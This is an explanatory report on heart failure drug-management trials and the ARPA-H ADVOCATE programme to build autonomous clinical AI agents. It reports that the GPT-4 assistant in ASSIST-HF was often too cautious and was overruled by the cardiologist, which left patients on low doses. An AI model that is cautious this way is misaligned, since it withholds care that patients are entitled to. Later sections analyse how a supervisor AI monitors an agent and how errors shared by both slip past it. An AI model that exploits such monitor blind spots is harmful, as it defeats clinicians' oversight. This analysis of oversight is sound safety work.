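The alerts were also poorly timed. For the 17 events in the first phase that came with a recent high-risk score, the high-risk period had begun an average of 166 days earlier. A few very long periods may have raised that average, but a warning that lasts for months is little help in choosing which four days to give extra diuretic. Heart rhythm problems may also have set off some of the alerts. In the main trial, 76% of patients had atrial fibrillation or a related fast rhythm, and atrial fibrillation is a direct input to the score. Atrial fibrillation can bring on heart failure, but a patient may then need treatment for the rhythm more than a diuretic.

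The treatment itself may also have been wrong for these patients. About half of the courses in the first phase went to people with no new or worsening symptoms, and the process could only add diuretic. Clinicians using CardioMEMS can reduce the dose when the pressure is low, which may partly explain why pressure-guided care has done better. Calvanese and colleagues suggest that when an alert comes without obvious fluid build-up, clinicians should consider prioritizing the drugs that treat the disease itself, whose benefits often appear within 10 to 20 days. The study doctors in the first phase had instructions to review these drugs after each course, but the heart failure drug they changed most often was the diuretic, in 25 of 47 cases.

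The extra diuretic is a less likely cause of the additional events. Only about 14 of the 80 events came after an alert with prompt treatment, well short of the excess of 40 even if the diuretic caused all of them. Courses that started later could have done some harm, but there were only three related serious adverse events in 931 courses. Chance, the difference in earlier heart attacks and closer attention from doctors are all more plausible explanations.

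The data do not show which of the three explanations is right, and all may be partly true. Either a poor alert or a weak dose could explain the small weight loss. John Mandrola, the cardiologist who wrote the Sensible Medicine article, considers the discussion irrelevant because the strategy failed and nobody should pay for the monitor for this purpose. That is a reasonable conclusion about the strategy as tested, but anyone designing the next system still needs to know whether to change the alert, the checks or the drug.

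### Would software have done better without the nurse?

Even if human caution blocked useful treatment, the trial does not support removing the nurse, because it had no group in which software started the diuretic by itself. It compared ordinary care with a process that included a nurse, and both groups had clinicians.

Much of the delay also came from the protocol, which had nurses wait 14 days after a drug change and 7 days after a fever. A program with the same rules would have waited just as long. It could have saved time only where someone had to reach the patient by phone or get a doctor's approval. The investigators could shorten a waiting period and still keep everyone involved in the process.

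Dropping the checks altogether would mean giving diuretics to the patients they were meant to protect. Pneumonia can raise the score, as it can with HeartLogic, and Kahwash and colleagues point out that giving a diuretic then delays the right treatment. A program could read blood pressure from a home monitor, but it would need answers from the patient or up-to-date records to detect a new cough or a drug change at another hospital.

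A randomised trial could test the checks one at a time. For instance, patients with a high-risk score and a recent drug change, but normal blood pressure and no other illness, could receive the extra diuretic either immediately or after the usual wait. If those treated immediately did better, the waiting rule would be too strict, whether a person or an AI applied it.

In an editorial quoted by the American College of Cardiology, Tariq Ahmad and Andrew Sauer argue that future trials should treat the whole path from alert to action as the intervention. They want investigators to plan in advance to measure how long staff take to acknowledge and respond to an alert, what share of alerts they act on within 48 to 72 hours, how often they override the recommendation, why they defer treatment, and whether they complete each further step. With such records, researchers could have distinguished the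 delays in ALLEVIATE-HF caused by waiting for people from those the rules required.

These measures would not show whether the treatment was right. A program that started a diuretic within seconds of every alert would have an excellent response time and no overrides, even if some patients had pneumonia. Investigators would also need to record how many treated patients had excess fluid and what happened to those who did not.

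## A language model that proposes heart failure drug changes

The extra diuretic in ALLEVIATE-HF lasted four days, but starting patients on the drugs that reduce deaths and increasing those drugs to full doses takes months of small steps, which many patients never complete. ASSIST-HF SIRIO, a pilot trial at the Lister Hospital in Stevenage, England, used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to propose the drug changes. Staff with no medical training talked to the patients, and a cardiologist outside the room approved, altered or rejected each proposal.

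Navarese, Leader and colleagues published the trial's main report, *AI-Guided GDMT Optimization After HFrEF Hospitalization*, in February 2026. GDMT is guideline-directed medical therapy, and HFrEF is heart failure in which the heart pumps weakly. *Design and Architecture of a Generative-AI-Supported, Nonphysician-Delivered Model for GDMT Optimization* (2026), by the same team, describes the software and the safeguards.

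The team screened 75 patients in hospital with heart failure. It excluded five with previous heart failure, three with advanced kidney disease and one with severe cognitive impairment. Six others declined. The remaining 60, all newly diagnosed, joined the trial around the time they went home. Half had visits with the AI assistant every two weeks for 12 weeks. The other half had the hospital's usual follow-up with doctors or specialist nurses, at intervals that depended on need and available appointments.

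### One visit with the assistant

1. A day or two before the visit, the patient has a blood test for kidney function, potassium and NT-proBNP, a substance that the heart releases under strain.
2. A research administrator sees or phones the patient and works through a script about symptoms, weight, blood pressure, pulse and current drugs.
3. The administrator enters the answers and the blood results into a secure website, without the patient's name.
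4. The software looks up guideline passages that fit the case and passes them to GPT-4 with the patient's data. GPT-4 proposes what to do about each class of drug.
5. A consultant cardiologist reviews the proposal while the visit is still going on, and accepts it, changes part of it or rejects it.
6. The administrator tells the patient the agreed plan, the cardiologist issues any prescription, and a letter goes to the patient and the GP.

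This is case-by-case approval. The cardiologist always made the final decision, but had no contact with the patient and relied on what the administrator had collected. Nobody with clinical training listened to the patient's lungs or felt the ankles for fluid at these visits. The administrators had learned to grade symptoms and to call the cardiologist immediately if they heard a warning sign.

### How guideline text reaches the model

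A language model on its own relies on training data that may be out of date, and it can state invented facts fluently. The assistant, SIRIO-HF, therefore uses *retrieval-augmented generation*. Before the model answers, software searches a fixed collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the model's instructions. Navarese and colleagues built the collection from heart failure guidelines and consensus papers, including their dosing tables and flowcharts.

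Cardiologists wrote the rest of the prompt, the instructions given to GPT-4. It requires GPT-4 to consider the retrieved passages, to use the guidelines to justify every change, and to propose only starting, adjusting or postponing a drug. The answer lists each drug class, with a reason for each proposal and an order of priority.

Retrieval lets the team replace the documents without retraining the model. The assistant followed the 2021 European guideline and its 2023 update, which predate the August 2026 guideline. Retrieval does less to ensure that the model applies a correct passage correctly to the patient. *Generative AI-Powered Virtual Assistant for Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy Optimization* (Bareeqa and Humayun, 2026), a critical letter about the trial, cites reviews in which medical systems of this kind still gave potentially harmful answers and did worse on patient cases than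 on questions of fact.

A test in Athens found only a modest benefit from retrieval. In *Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure*, Zakynthinos, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems the details of 200 patients who had arrived at hospital breathless, half of whom had heart failure. A system that retrieved European guidelines got the main diagnosis right in 77.5% of cases. Without retrieval, the standard version of ChatGPT was right in 77.0% and the paid version in 86.5%. Retrieval did bring the timing of drug treatment closer to the physicians' choices. Emergency diagnosis differs from titration, for which the guidelines give explicit steps. The systems agreed with physicians most often on the guideline-recommended drugs.

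The two versions of ChatGPT in that test ran a model with the same name, GPT-5.5 Instant, but one was right in 19 more cases than the other. Deterministic rules would have given identical answers. This variability is a drawback for drug doses because a hospital that investigates a bad proposal may not be able to reproduce it.

Before the trial, Navarese and colleagues ran the assistant on hundreds of real, anonymised cases, and a cardiologist reviewed each answer. When the cardiologist disagreed with the assistant, the team revised the prompt, the document search or the safety limits. They repeated this until the senior cardiologists were satisfied. The team does not mention a final test on fresh cases, like the one HeartLogic's developers ran, so the assistant may do worse on new patients than on the cases used to revise it.

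Bareeqa and Humayun object that the team published no accuracy figures from this stage, so outsiders cannot judge how good the assistant was when it was first used with patients. Navarese (2026), *Reply*, calls the criticism inaccurate and points to the team's description of the process, but it still gives no figures, so the objection stands on this point.

### Limits and warning signs

The prompt also contains what Navarese and colleagues call hard constraints. The assistant must not start certain drugs or raise their doses if the patient's pulse, blood pressure or kidney filtration is below a set value, or if potassium is too high. The limits differ from drug to drug.

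A second set of rules covers warning signs, or "red flags":

- Symptoms: breathlessness at rest or when lying flat, fainting, chest pain
- Measurements: low blood pressure, a slow pulse, low oxygen
- Blood results: high potassium, a marked fall in kidney function

If any of these is present, the assistant must withhold dose increases and recommend that a clinician take over. An administrator who hears of a worrying symptom also calls the cardiologist directly, so this safeguard does not rely on the model alone.

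Navarese and colleagues say that the prompt contains the hard constraints, but they don't say whether a separate program also checks GPT-4's answer. A language model usually follows an instruction such as "do not raise this drug if potassium is above 5.5", but it isn't guaranteed to. A few lines of ordinary code that compare the proposal with the blood result would block the increase every time, provided the result was correct. Such a check may not matter much when a cardiologist reads every proposal, but it would matter a great deal for an autonomous agent of the kind that ADVOCATE is meant to produce.

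### An invented patient

Suppose a 66-year-old woman left hospital four weeks ago with newly diagnosed heart failure and a heart that pumps weakly. She takes 2.5 mg of bisoprolol (a beta-blocker) a day, a low dose of ramipril (an ACE inhibitor) and a full dose of an SGLT2 inhibitor. She has not started an MRA. The trial's numerical limits were set in its protocol, but this example uses the limits that Gori and colleagues give for nurses.

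| | Week 4 | Week 6 | Needed to raise a dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper blood pressure (mmHg) | 112 | 94 | Above 100 |
| Pulse | 74 | 58 | Above 60, for the beta-blocker |
| Kidney filtration (ml/min) | 52 | 44 | Above 30, for ramipril or an MRA |
| Potassium (mmol/L) | 5.2 | 5.6 | Below 5.5, for ramipril or an MRA |
| Symptoms | Nothing new | Fainted once on standing | No warning signs |

At week 4, the limits permit more bisoprolol, more ramipril and a first dose of an MRA. But ramipril and MRAs both raise potassium, and hers is already close to the limit. The assistant might propose doubling the bisoprolol to 5 mg, keeping the ramipril dose the same and postponing the MRA until the next blood test. The cardiologist could accept this, but another might start a small dose of the MRA now and repeat the blood test within a week, because each postponement means two more weeks without a drug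 that lowers the risk of death.

Two weeks later she has fainted. Her blood pressure, pulse and potassium are all outside the limits, so the assistant withholds every dose increase and recommends that a clinician take over. The information the administrator entered doesn't show whether the cause is the higher bisoprolol dose, dehydration or a dangerous heart rhythm. Somebody has to examine her and record an ECG. The rules worked as intended, but the cardiologist now has to make the difficult decision, so a trial that works this way provides little evidence of how the software would handle such a patient alone.

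Now suppose her potassium at week 4 was really 5.8 and the administrator typed 4.8. Neither the assistant nor a cardiologist who saw only the entered values would have much reason to hold back the MRA. Human review does little to catch errors in data that both the model and the reviewer rely on. Sending the laboratory's result straight to the software would be a better safeguard against this typing error.

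### What the trial found

Navarese and colleagues report that after 12 weeks, patients in the AI group had better dosing in every drug class, lower NT-proBNP and fewer hospital admissions than those in usual care. They do not give the sizes of these differences in the methods paper. Patients also rated the assistant highly acceptable.

The trial had 30 patients in each group, too few for the fall in admissions to be more than a hint. Even if nobody in the AI group had been readmitted, the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least six control patients had been (p = 0.02 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). With five, it would have narrowly missed significance. The team chose the trial's size for practical reasons, without a power calculation, and treats its p-values as exploratory. The trial was also unblinded, which matters more for admissions than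 for a laboratory value such as NT-proBNP.

Navarese reports that the cardiologist and the assistant agreed on 100% of proposals early in the trial and 93.4% at the end of treatment. They disagreed mostly because the cardiologist thought the assistant was too cautious, for example when potassium was borderline. None of the disagreements concerned safety. The team had claimed only that there were no *safety* disagreements, but Bareeqa and Humayun had called "zero disagreements" implausible.

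The disagreements probably came late because the first steps in treatment are often obvious, since a newly diagnosed patient starts with several drugs missing or at low doses. As the doses rise, blood pressure falls, potassium increases and more decisions are close to a limit. Agreement in the early weeks is therefore a poor guide to how the assistant would perform over a whole course of titration.

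Agreement is also weaker evidence because the cardiologist saw the proposal before making a decision, so automation bias could have increased it. In Athens, by contrast, the physicians had treated their patients months before the AI systems were given the cases. A future trial could measure agreement more fairly by asking the cardiologist to write down a plan before seeing the proposal.

Too much caution is the safer mistake at any one visit, but over months it leaves patients on low doses, which is the problem the assistant was supposed to solve. Without a cardiologist to overrule the assistant, some of these patients would have waited longer for a drug they could tolerate.

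### Better software or more visits?

Patients in the AI group saw a clinician every two weeks and had frequent blood tests, while control patients waited for an appointment. Bareeqa and Humayun argue that nobody can credit the AI with the benefit without a control group that saw clinicians equally often.

STRONG-HF, a much larger trial, shows how much clinicians can achieve with frequent visits. It randomised 1,078 patients hospitalised with heart failure in 14 countries. Patients in the rapid group received at least half the full dose of three drug classes before going home, and doctors aimed for full doses two weeks later (Aggarwal, 2025, *Rapid titration of heart failure therapies by etiology*). These patients had a physical examination and blood tests at 1, 2, 3 and 6 weeks and at 90 days (*Changes in Liver Function Tests, Congestion, and Prognosis After Acute Heart Failure*). Specialists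 raised a dose only if these indicated that it was safe, according to the EU Clinical Trials Register.

*High-intensity care for GDMT titration* gives the share of patients on the target dose after 90 days:

| Drug class | Rapid titration | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-blockers | 49% | 4% |
| ACE inhibitors and their relatives | 55% | 2% |
| MRAs | 84% | 46% |

Within 180 days, 15.2% of the rapid group had died or returned to hospital with heart failure, compared with 23.3% in usual care (risk ratio 0.66, 95% confidence interval 0.50–0.86), or about one fewer patient for every 12 treated. The trial's safety board stopped it early because the benefit was clear, and stopping early for benefit tends to make the benefit look somewhat larger than it is. Even so, five visits in 90 days with a clear dosing plan greatly improved treatment without a language model. The AI group in Stevenage had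 about six visits in 12 weeks, so one would expect better dosing than in usual care whether a person or a language model proposed the doses.

The STRONG-HF results are also a reason to keep checking patients closely. Adverse events affected 41% of the rapid group and 29% of the usual-care group, though serious ones were about equally common, according to *Guideline-directed medical therapy for HFrEF*. Clinicians were supposed to aim for full doses at week 2, but *Optimization of Evidence-Based Heart Failure Medications After an Acute Heart Failure Admission* notes that some patients did not get them by then. ASSIST-HF kept the frequent visits and blood tests but replaced the physical examination with a script, and 30 patients are too few to show whether anything is lost without the examination.

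A clear plan for which drug comes next may matter as much as frequent contact. In a study funded by the drug company Novartis, Duehmke, a cardiologist in King's Lynn, and colleagues tested a streamlined prescribing protocol that cut the time needed to optimise treatment from 112 days to 29, with half as many clinic visits. ASSIST-HF changed the number of visits, the blood tests, the dosing plan and the source of the proposals at once, so its results do not show how much each contributed.

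Navarese replies that frequent contact was an intentional part of the design, "not a confounder". That is a fair answer for a hospital deciding whether to buy the whole package. But it does not support the methods paper's conclusion that integrating the assistant improved treatment, because the hospital might get the same result from the same administrators and visits with a printed dosing chart.

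Separating the two would take a far larger trial. Suppose clinicians who see patients every two weeks get half of them to target doses, and investigators want to show that the AI assistant is no more than 10 percentage points worse. With p for the share who reach the target and d for the margin, the usual formula gives

n per group = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 2 × 0.25 × 7.84 / 0.01 ≈ 390.

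That is about 780 patients, 13 times as many as in ASSIST-HF.

### Remote titration without a language model

Simpler software has done well in the same role. Medly Titrate, a trial with 108 patients at one specialist centre, used home measurements, a set of rules and nurses to review doses every two weeks. After six months, 82.1% of its patients had reached their full or highest tolerable doses, compared with 53.8% in usual care. *Digital and algorithmic strategies for guideline-directed medical therapy initiation and up-titration* (Gautam, GC and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this trial and five others. In one of the other five, Hózhó, clinicians treated rural American Indian patients by telephone, using a blood pressure cuff at home. Within 30 days, patients were collecting more drug classes from the pharmacy in 66.2% of periods with the programme and 13.1% of those without it.

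Alerts without follow-up did worse. In PROMPT-AHF, software reminded hospital doctors which drugs a patient was missing, but 34% of patients went home on an additional drug class whether or not their doctor saw the alert. In another trial, an alert during an appointment did help, and 30% of patients started an MRA compared with 12% in usual care. Gautam and colleagues conclude that software works best as part of a routine of repeated checks. *A Pragmatic Low-Cost Digital Support Pathway for GDMT Optimization in Ambulatory HFrEF* likewise suggests that the intensity of follow-up may matter more than the technology.

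Two American trials led by Adam DeVore of Duke University tested platforms that send dosing recommendations to a patient's own clinicians. *Digital Platform to Optimize Guideline-Directed Heart Failure Therapy* (DeVore, Majmudar and colleagues, 2026) reports the AIM-POWER trial, and *Remote digital intervention targeting heart failure medical therapy* (DeVore, Green and colleagues, 2026) reports VITAL-HF. Both trials measured a therapy score that rises as patients take more of the recommended drugs at higher doses.

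| | AIM-POWER | VITAL-HF |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 122 at 21 sites | 178 at 7 sites |
| Measured at home | Weight daily; blood pressure and pulse twice a day | Vital signs and symptoms daily |
| What clinicians received | Dosing recommendations every two weeks | Patient data with recommendations; health coaches helped carry out the clinicians' plans |
| Follow-up | 90 days | 6 months |
| Range of the score | 0–8 | 0–12 |
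| Average rise with the platform | 1.72 | 2.0 |
| Average rise with usual care | 0.44 | 1.4 |

The effect was larger in AIM-POWER, though the comparison is approximate because the two studies used different scores. The difference in AIM-POWER was 1.28 points, or 16% of its scoring scale, while the adjusted difference in VITAL-HF was 0.78 points (95% confidence interval 0.21–1.34), or 6.5% of its scoring scale. Control patients in VITAL-HF also had twice as long to catch up under usual care, and they too received a connected blood pressure cuff and weighing scale. Daily self-measurement alone may have prompted some of them, or their doctors, to act.

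VITAL-HF recorded four possible safety events with the platform and seven with usual care. These numbers are too small to show that the platform was safer, but they do not suggest that faster titration caused harm. Duke Health's *Remote Health Care Helps Heart Failure Patients Get the Right Medications Faster* reports that hospital and emergency visits did not increase. The company that owns the platform paid for the study.

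Both trials used a therapy score, which measures prescribing, so neither shows that patients lived longer. But in these two randomised trials, at 28 sites in all, clinicians who received regular data and recommendations clearly improved therapy scores while still making every decision themselves. To justify its use, a language model assistant such as SIRIO-HF would have to do better than that, or do as well with less of a clinician's time.

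### How much supervision is minimal?

A consultant cardiologist reviewed every proposal in real time, though Navarese and colleagues write of "minimal remote medical supervision". Thirty patients with six visits each make about 180 reviews. The team does not report how long a review took, so readers cannot tell how much specialist time the assistant saved.

If a patient in usual care has two half-hour appointments in 12 weeks, six reviews must each take under ten minutes to save specialist time. At three minutes a review, the saving would be 42 minutes per patient. But the quicker the review, the less likely the cardiologist is to notice that a proposal doesn't fit the patient. The saving also depends on who would otherwise do the work. Specialist nurses handle some of the usual follow-up at the Lister Hospital, so the assistant may partly replace nurses' time with a consultant's, which is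 scarcer and costs more.

Public claims about the assistant go beyond what the trial tested. The Christ Hospital's *AI Assistant Helps Recently Hospitalized Patients with Heart Failure Diagnosis* (2026), a press release from the American hospital where Navarese is a senior scholar, presents the assistant as something patients can use instead of calling the doctor on duty and promotes it for rural areas without cardiologists. In the trial, patients never used the assistant, and a cardiologist was available at every visit. The cardiologist could work remotely, so the model might well help a rural clinic, but the clinic would still need a cardiologist's involvement. The press release also names Navarese as the assistant's creator, which is another reason for an independent team to run a trial.

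### What 180 visits can show about safety

The absence of safety disagreements is encouraging, but 180 visits is a small sample. By the rule of three, even with no unsafe proposals in those visits, the true rate could be as high as 3/180, or 1.7% of visits. At that rate, about one patient in ten would receive at least one unsafe proposal over six visits.

Even this bound is too optimistic, because each patient's six visits are not independent. If the risk depends mainly on the patient, the effective sample size is 30, and the bound rises to about 10% of patients. The trial also excluded people with the most advanced kidney disease, dementia or other severe illness, many of whom have the least room for error in their doses.

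The count covers only proposals that the cardiologist recognised as unsafe. A mistake that both the model and the cardiologist missed would count as agreement, though the blood test before the next visit would usually show high potassium or falling kidney function.

A study would need about 3,000 visits without an unsafe proposal to show that fewer than one visit in 1,000 leads to one. That would take 500 patients with six visits each if the visits were independent, and as many as 3,000 patients if the risk depends mainly on the patient. A cardiologist could oversee every visit. If the cardiologist recorded a decision before seeing each proposal, the researchers could count how often the assistant would have caused harm on its own without exposing anyone to that harm. The ASSIST-HF investigators did not attempt this, and Navarese states that the trial "does not assess autonomous AI".

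## The US programme to build an autonomous heart failure agent

In ASSIST-HF, a cardiologist had to approve every drug change that the language model proposed. ADVOCATE, a programme run by the US health research agency ARPA-H, is paying three companies to build software that could make such changes without waiting for approval. A separately built AI system would monitor that software and pass doubtful decisions to a clinician.

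ARPA-H invited proposals in January 2026 and named the winning teams in September. Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc are each building an agent, which ARPA-H defines as a system that pursues set goals with minimal human oversight. Stanford University is building the supervisor. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, will test the software in hospitals and clinics, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate it independently.

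ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million in the first year of a four-year, $62.7 million programme. Tempus (2026) says its award is worth up to $9.5 million, and UpDoc can receive up to $9.2 million (Pennic, 2026, *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*). Kaiser Permanente can receive up to $16 million over three years.

The companies must apply to the FDA within 24 months of receiving their contracts. The other steps below come from ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), the full call for proposals. The dates are counted from September 2026, the assumed start of the contracts.

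| Month | Approximate date | Planned step |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | June 2027 | The Johns Hopkins laboratory tests prototypes on synthetic patients |
| 12 | September 2027 | ARPA-H decides which teams continue |
| 21 | June 2028 | The laboratory compares the agents with cardiologists, using real or simulated patients |
| 24 | September 2028 | The FDA application is due, and ARPA-H again decides which teams continue |
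| 25–39 | Until December 2029 | Health systems randomise patients to an agent or usual care |

### What an agent may do alone

A doctor would prescribe the agent to a patient with heart failure or a past heart attack, and it would look after them between visits. ARPA-H wants it to manage prescription orders and change existing prescriptions by itself, for heart failure and related conditions such as high blood pressure. It could also move appointments, advise on diet and exercise, and suggest diagnoses. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the programme, says in Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* that an agent should be able to do what a cardiologist could do over the phone, such as increase the dose of a drug.

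ARPA-H leaves health systems to decide which situations are risky enough to need a clinician's approval. One hospital might let the agent increase the dose of an MRA, which can raise potassium levels, while another might require a doctor's signature. ARPA-H also does not make clear whether the agent may start a new drug on its own. It lists new prescriptions among the agent's outputs, but in describing the autonomous functions it mentions only prescription orders and changes to existing prescriptions.

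ARPA-H is clearer about wanting more automation than about where it should stop. It writes that the supervisor's main purpose is to "get past the current paradigm" in which clinicians approve the software's output before anything happens to the patient. In its *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, ARPA-H tells applicants that "more automation is preferred". It reasons that if clinicians must sign off on every decision, the agent can treat only as many patients as the available clinicians have time to review.

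### Does a language model choose the dose?

| Company | What handles the conversation and data | What decides on a drug change |
|---|---|---|
| Atman Health | A language model talks to patients and interprets their records | Deterministic rules |
| UpDoc | Conversational AI | Rules written by clinicians check every proposed action against approved protocols |
| Tempus AI | An extension of Olivia, the company's health app, which also monitors records and home heart-rate readings | Not announced |

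Atman has described its design in the most detail. In *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care*, Hodson (2026) reports that the company's rules include more than 9,000 clinical criteria and 6,900 titration profiles. Before proposing a drug, the software checks for reasons not to give it, and it records the logic and evidence behind each recommendation. Rahul Patel, Atman's chief executive, argues that a language model cannot be left to act alone "on reasoning nobody can examine".

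This design prevents the language model from inventing a dose or overriding a safety limit. It also makes mistakes reproducible, so engineers can find the rule responsible and correct it. But the rules can only use the facts they receive. UpDoc's insulin software has a similar structure, and Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) identifies the main risk from its language model as extracting the wrong facts or sending them to the wrong place.

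Suppose a patient taking 5 mg of bisoprolol, a beta-blocker, tells the agent, "I went down on the stairs yesterday." The patient means a collapse, but the language model records a walk down the stairs. The record shows a pulse of 66, an upper blood pressure of 108 and no fainting, so a sound dosing rule raises the dose to 7.5 mg. The software could reduce this risk by asking directly about fainting, refusing to continue without a yes or no, and reading the answers back to the patient. Atman's language model also interprets medical records, so it could similarly mistake an old blood result for a current one or list a drug that the patient no longer takes.

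UpDoc's design may differ from Atman's. ARPA-H says that UpDoc's rules validate proposed actions, but does not say what proposes them. If a language model does, the rules would block a forbidden dose but not a poor choice among permitted ones, and two patients with identical data could receive different treatment. Rules that check proposals would also fail to correct excessive caution, because there is nothing to check when the agent proposes no change. Excessive caution was the fault that the cardiologist in ASSIST-HF corrected most often.

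Rules can be wrong. If Atman picks a bad value for a disputed limit, such as the lowest pulse at which a beta-blocker dose can safely be raised, the mistake will affect every patient. Rules can also conflict, and nine thousand criteria form about 40 million pairs, too many for people to check by hand. But a computer can run the rules on large numbers of invented patients and look for dangerous results.

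The argument for giving a language model more of the decision is that patients mention things no rule covers. A patient might say he has moved in with his daughter and now eats much saltier food. A doctor would take that into account before changing the diuretic, and a language model might too. ARPA-H wants agents that capture such "relevant nuances". The law firm Steptoe predicts that later products will gradually shift more of the decision to the language model.

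Tempus promises an agent that can deliver care "without direct human intervention", but the company has not said whether rules or a language model will choose the dose. According to ARPA-H, the agent will monitor patients continuously and analyse a case in more depth when it detects a meaningful change, but that description does not cover what limits the agent's decisions.

### UpDoc's insulin software

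The nearest precedent is UpDoc's software for adults with type 2 diabetes, which the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025. UpDoc announced the clearance six months later. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, the company describes the product as the first cleared medical software with a language model that patients use directly.

The doctor sets the treatment plan: the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target, the formula for adjusting the dose, and what to do if blood sugar goes too low or too high. The patient reports blood sugar, meals, symptoms and missed doses by voice or text, and a glucose monitor can send readings directly. The software then calculates the next dose and tells the patient. Sharif Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive and a primary care doctor, says in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for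 Clinical AI Agents?* that the agent may not go beyond what he has authorised for that patient. He says doctors still double-check the system in the hospitals now introducing it.

The FDA judged the software equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin-dosing product, without relying on a trial. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "not applicable". UpDoc supplied software documentation and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product without dangerous mistakes.

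The FDA also approved certain future changes in advance, provided that the dosing logic stays deterministic. For example, UpDoc may change the highest dose that a doctor can set, or the definition of low blood sugar symptoms. A new symptom definition can change which patients get a higher dose even if the dosing formula stays the same, so this condition is only a partial safeguard.

The trial usually cited in support of the product tested an earlier research system. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, which randomised 39 adults at four Stanford clinics. Seven did not complete enrolment, and the trial followed the other 32 for eight weeks. Half of the 32 spoke to an Amazon smart speaker for about two minutes a day. The system had no large language model. It used fixed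 rules to calculate the insulin dose from a plan the patient's clinician had approved.

| | Voice system (16 patients) | Usual care (16 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Blood sugar under control at 8 weeks | 13 (81%) | 4 (25%) |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Adherence to insulin, from patients' own logs | 82.9% | 50.2% |
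| Episodes of non-severe low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |

The difference in blood sugar control is too large to explain by chance (p = 0.005), but its size is uncertain. Average blood sugar rose in the usual-care group, which could make the system look better than it was. Vakili attributes the result to the number of dose changes and calls it "not particularly mysterious" that patients who get five times as much care do better. Both groups averaged 1.3 visits to a diabetes professional, so the extra adjustments did not require extra appointments, which is a point in favour of letting software act between visits.

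The trial provides much less evidence about safety. Nobody had severe low blood sugar, but because only 16 patients used the system, the true rate over eight weeks could have been as high as 17%.

### Why heart failure is harder than diabetes

UpDoc's insulin software adjusts treatment to bring a single measurement, blood sugar, to a target level, and the patient can check it at home every day. If the dose is too high, blood sugar falls, and a finger-prick test shows the drop within minutes.

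An agent for heart failure has to manage four classes of drug and usually a diuretic. If it can raise, lower or keep the dose of a beta-blocker, an ACE inhibitor, an MRA and a diuretic, it has 81 combinations to choose from at each step, compared with three for a single insulin dose. A reading often doesn't show which drug to change. Low blood pressure could come from any of the four, or from a stomach bug, and lowering the wrong dose could leave the patient dizzy and on too little of a drug that prolongs life. ADVOCATE also covers patients whose hearts pump normally but fill poorly, and these patients need different rules.

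The most dangerous side effects are also hard to detect at home. ARPA-H wants agents to use wearable devices that record heart rhythm, pulse, blood pressure, blood sugar, activity and weight, but none of these devices measures potassium or kidney function. Rahul Deo, Atman's chief medical officer, warns that one wrong adjustment can send a patient to the emergency department with high potassium, kidney injury or a disturbed heart rhythm. The agent therefore has to send the patient for a laboratory test, wait for the result, and refuse to raise the dose of certain drugs if the last result is too old.

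This requirement weakens the case for the agent in the places ARPA-H most wants to reach. A patient in a county without a cardiologist could talk to the agent at midnight, but might still have to drive a long way for a blood test every two weeks. A nurse or pharmacist who drew the blood could also check for swollen ankles, which the agent would otherwise have to ask about.

Success is also harder to recognise in heart failure than in diabetes, where a patient's glucose readings show whether the insulin dose was right. No home measurement shows that a higher dose of bisoprolol is prolonging a patient's life, so only a trial with many patients can establish whether the agent's decisions help patients.

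### Stanford's supervisor

Warraich expects the supervisor to be harder to build than the agents. It has to work for any disease and assess both what patients tell the agent and what the agent does in response. It then decides whether an action can go ahead or should go to a clinician. If the agent's reasoning deteriorates, the supervisor can stop it and switch it to a "safe mode".

Stanford's system has three stages, each using more computing power than the one before. ARPA-H names the stages but gives no details, so the examples here are only illustrations.

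1. An outlier filter picks out unusual cases, such as a dose far above what similar patients take.
2. A rule screen applies explicit limits. It might catch an increase in an MRA when potassium is already above 5.5.
3. An auditing agent investigates in depth, perhaps by comparing each statement in the first agent's reasoning with the patient's record and the guidelines. It gives a reason for its verdict on each claim, which a person can inspect.

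This saves money because the expensive audit covers few cases. But if each stage checks only the cases the previous one passes on, every stage has to pick out a serious error for it to be found. Three stages that each pick out 90% of the errors they receive would together find only 73%. To find 95%, each would have to pick out more than 98%. The first stage is a concern because it could miss cases like that of the patient who collapsed on the stairs. Raising bisoprolol from 5 to 7.5 mg is an ordinary step, so there is no reason an outlier filter would select it.

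ARPA-H has set targets for the second year. The agent should make serious errors less than 3% of the time, and the supervisor should be more than 95% able to "ascertain" the agent's accuracy. Suppose both only just meet these targets, and that the supervisor catches 95% of serious errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound decisions. Out of 10,000 decisions:

| | Serious error | Sound decision | Total |
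|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor flags | 285 | 485 | 770 |
| Supervisor lets through | 15 | 9,215 | 9,230 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

On these assumptions, the supervisor would be very useful. Clinicians would review 770 decisions instead of 10,000, and they would have good reason to stay alert because more than a third of the 770 would contain a serious error. Over six decisions, about one patient in 110 would face at least one serious error, compared with about one in six without the supervisor.

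However, this calculation depends on how the target is defined. If it only requires the supervisor to be right 95% of the time, a supervisor that approved every decision would meet it, because 97% of the agent's decisions are sound. The evaluators should therefore report separately how many errors the supervisor catches and how many sound decisions it flags.

### Could both systems make the same mistake?

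The calculation also assumes that the supervisor is as good at spotting this agent's errors as it is at spotting other errors. Suppose half of the 300 serious errors come from something that misleads both systems. The supervisor would miss all 150 and 5% of the rest, letting through about 158 errors instead of 15.

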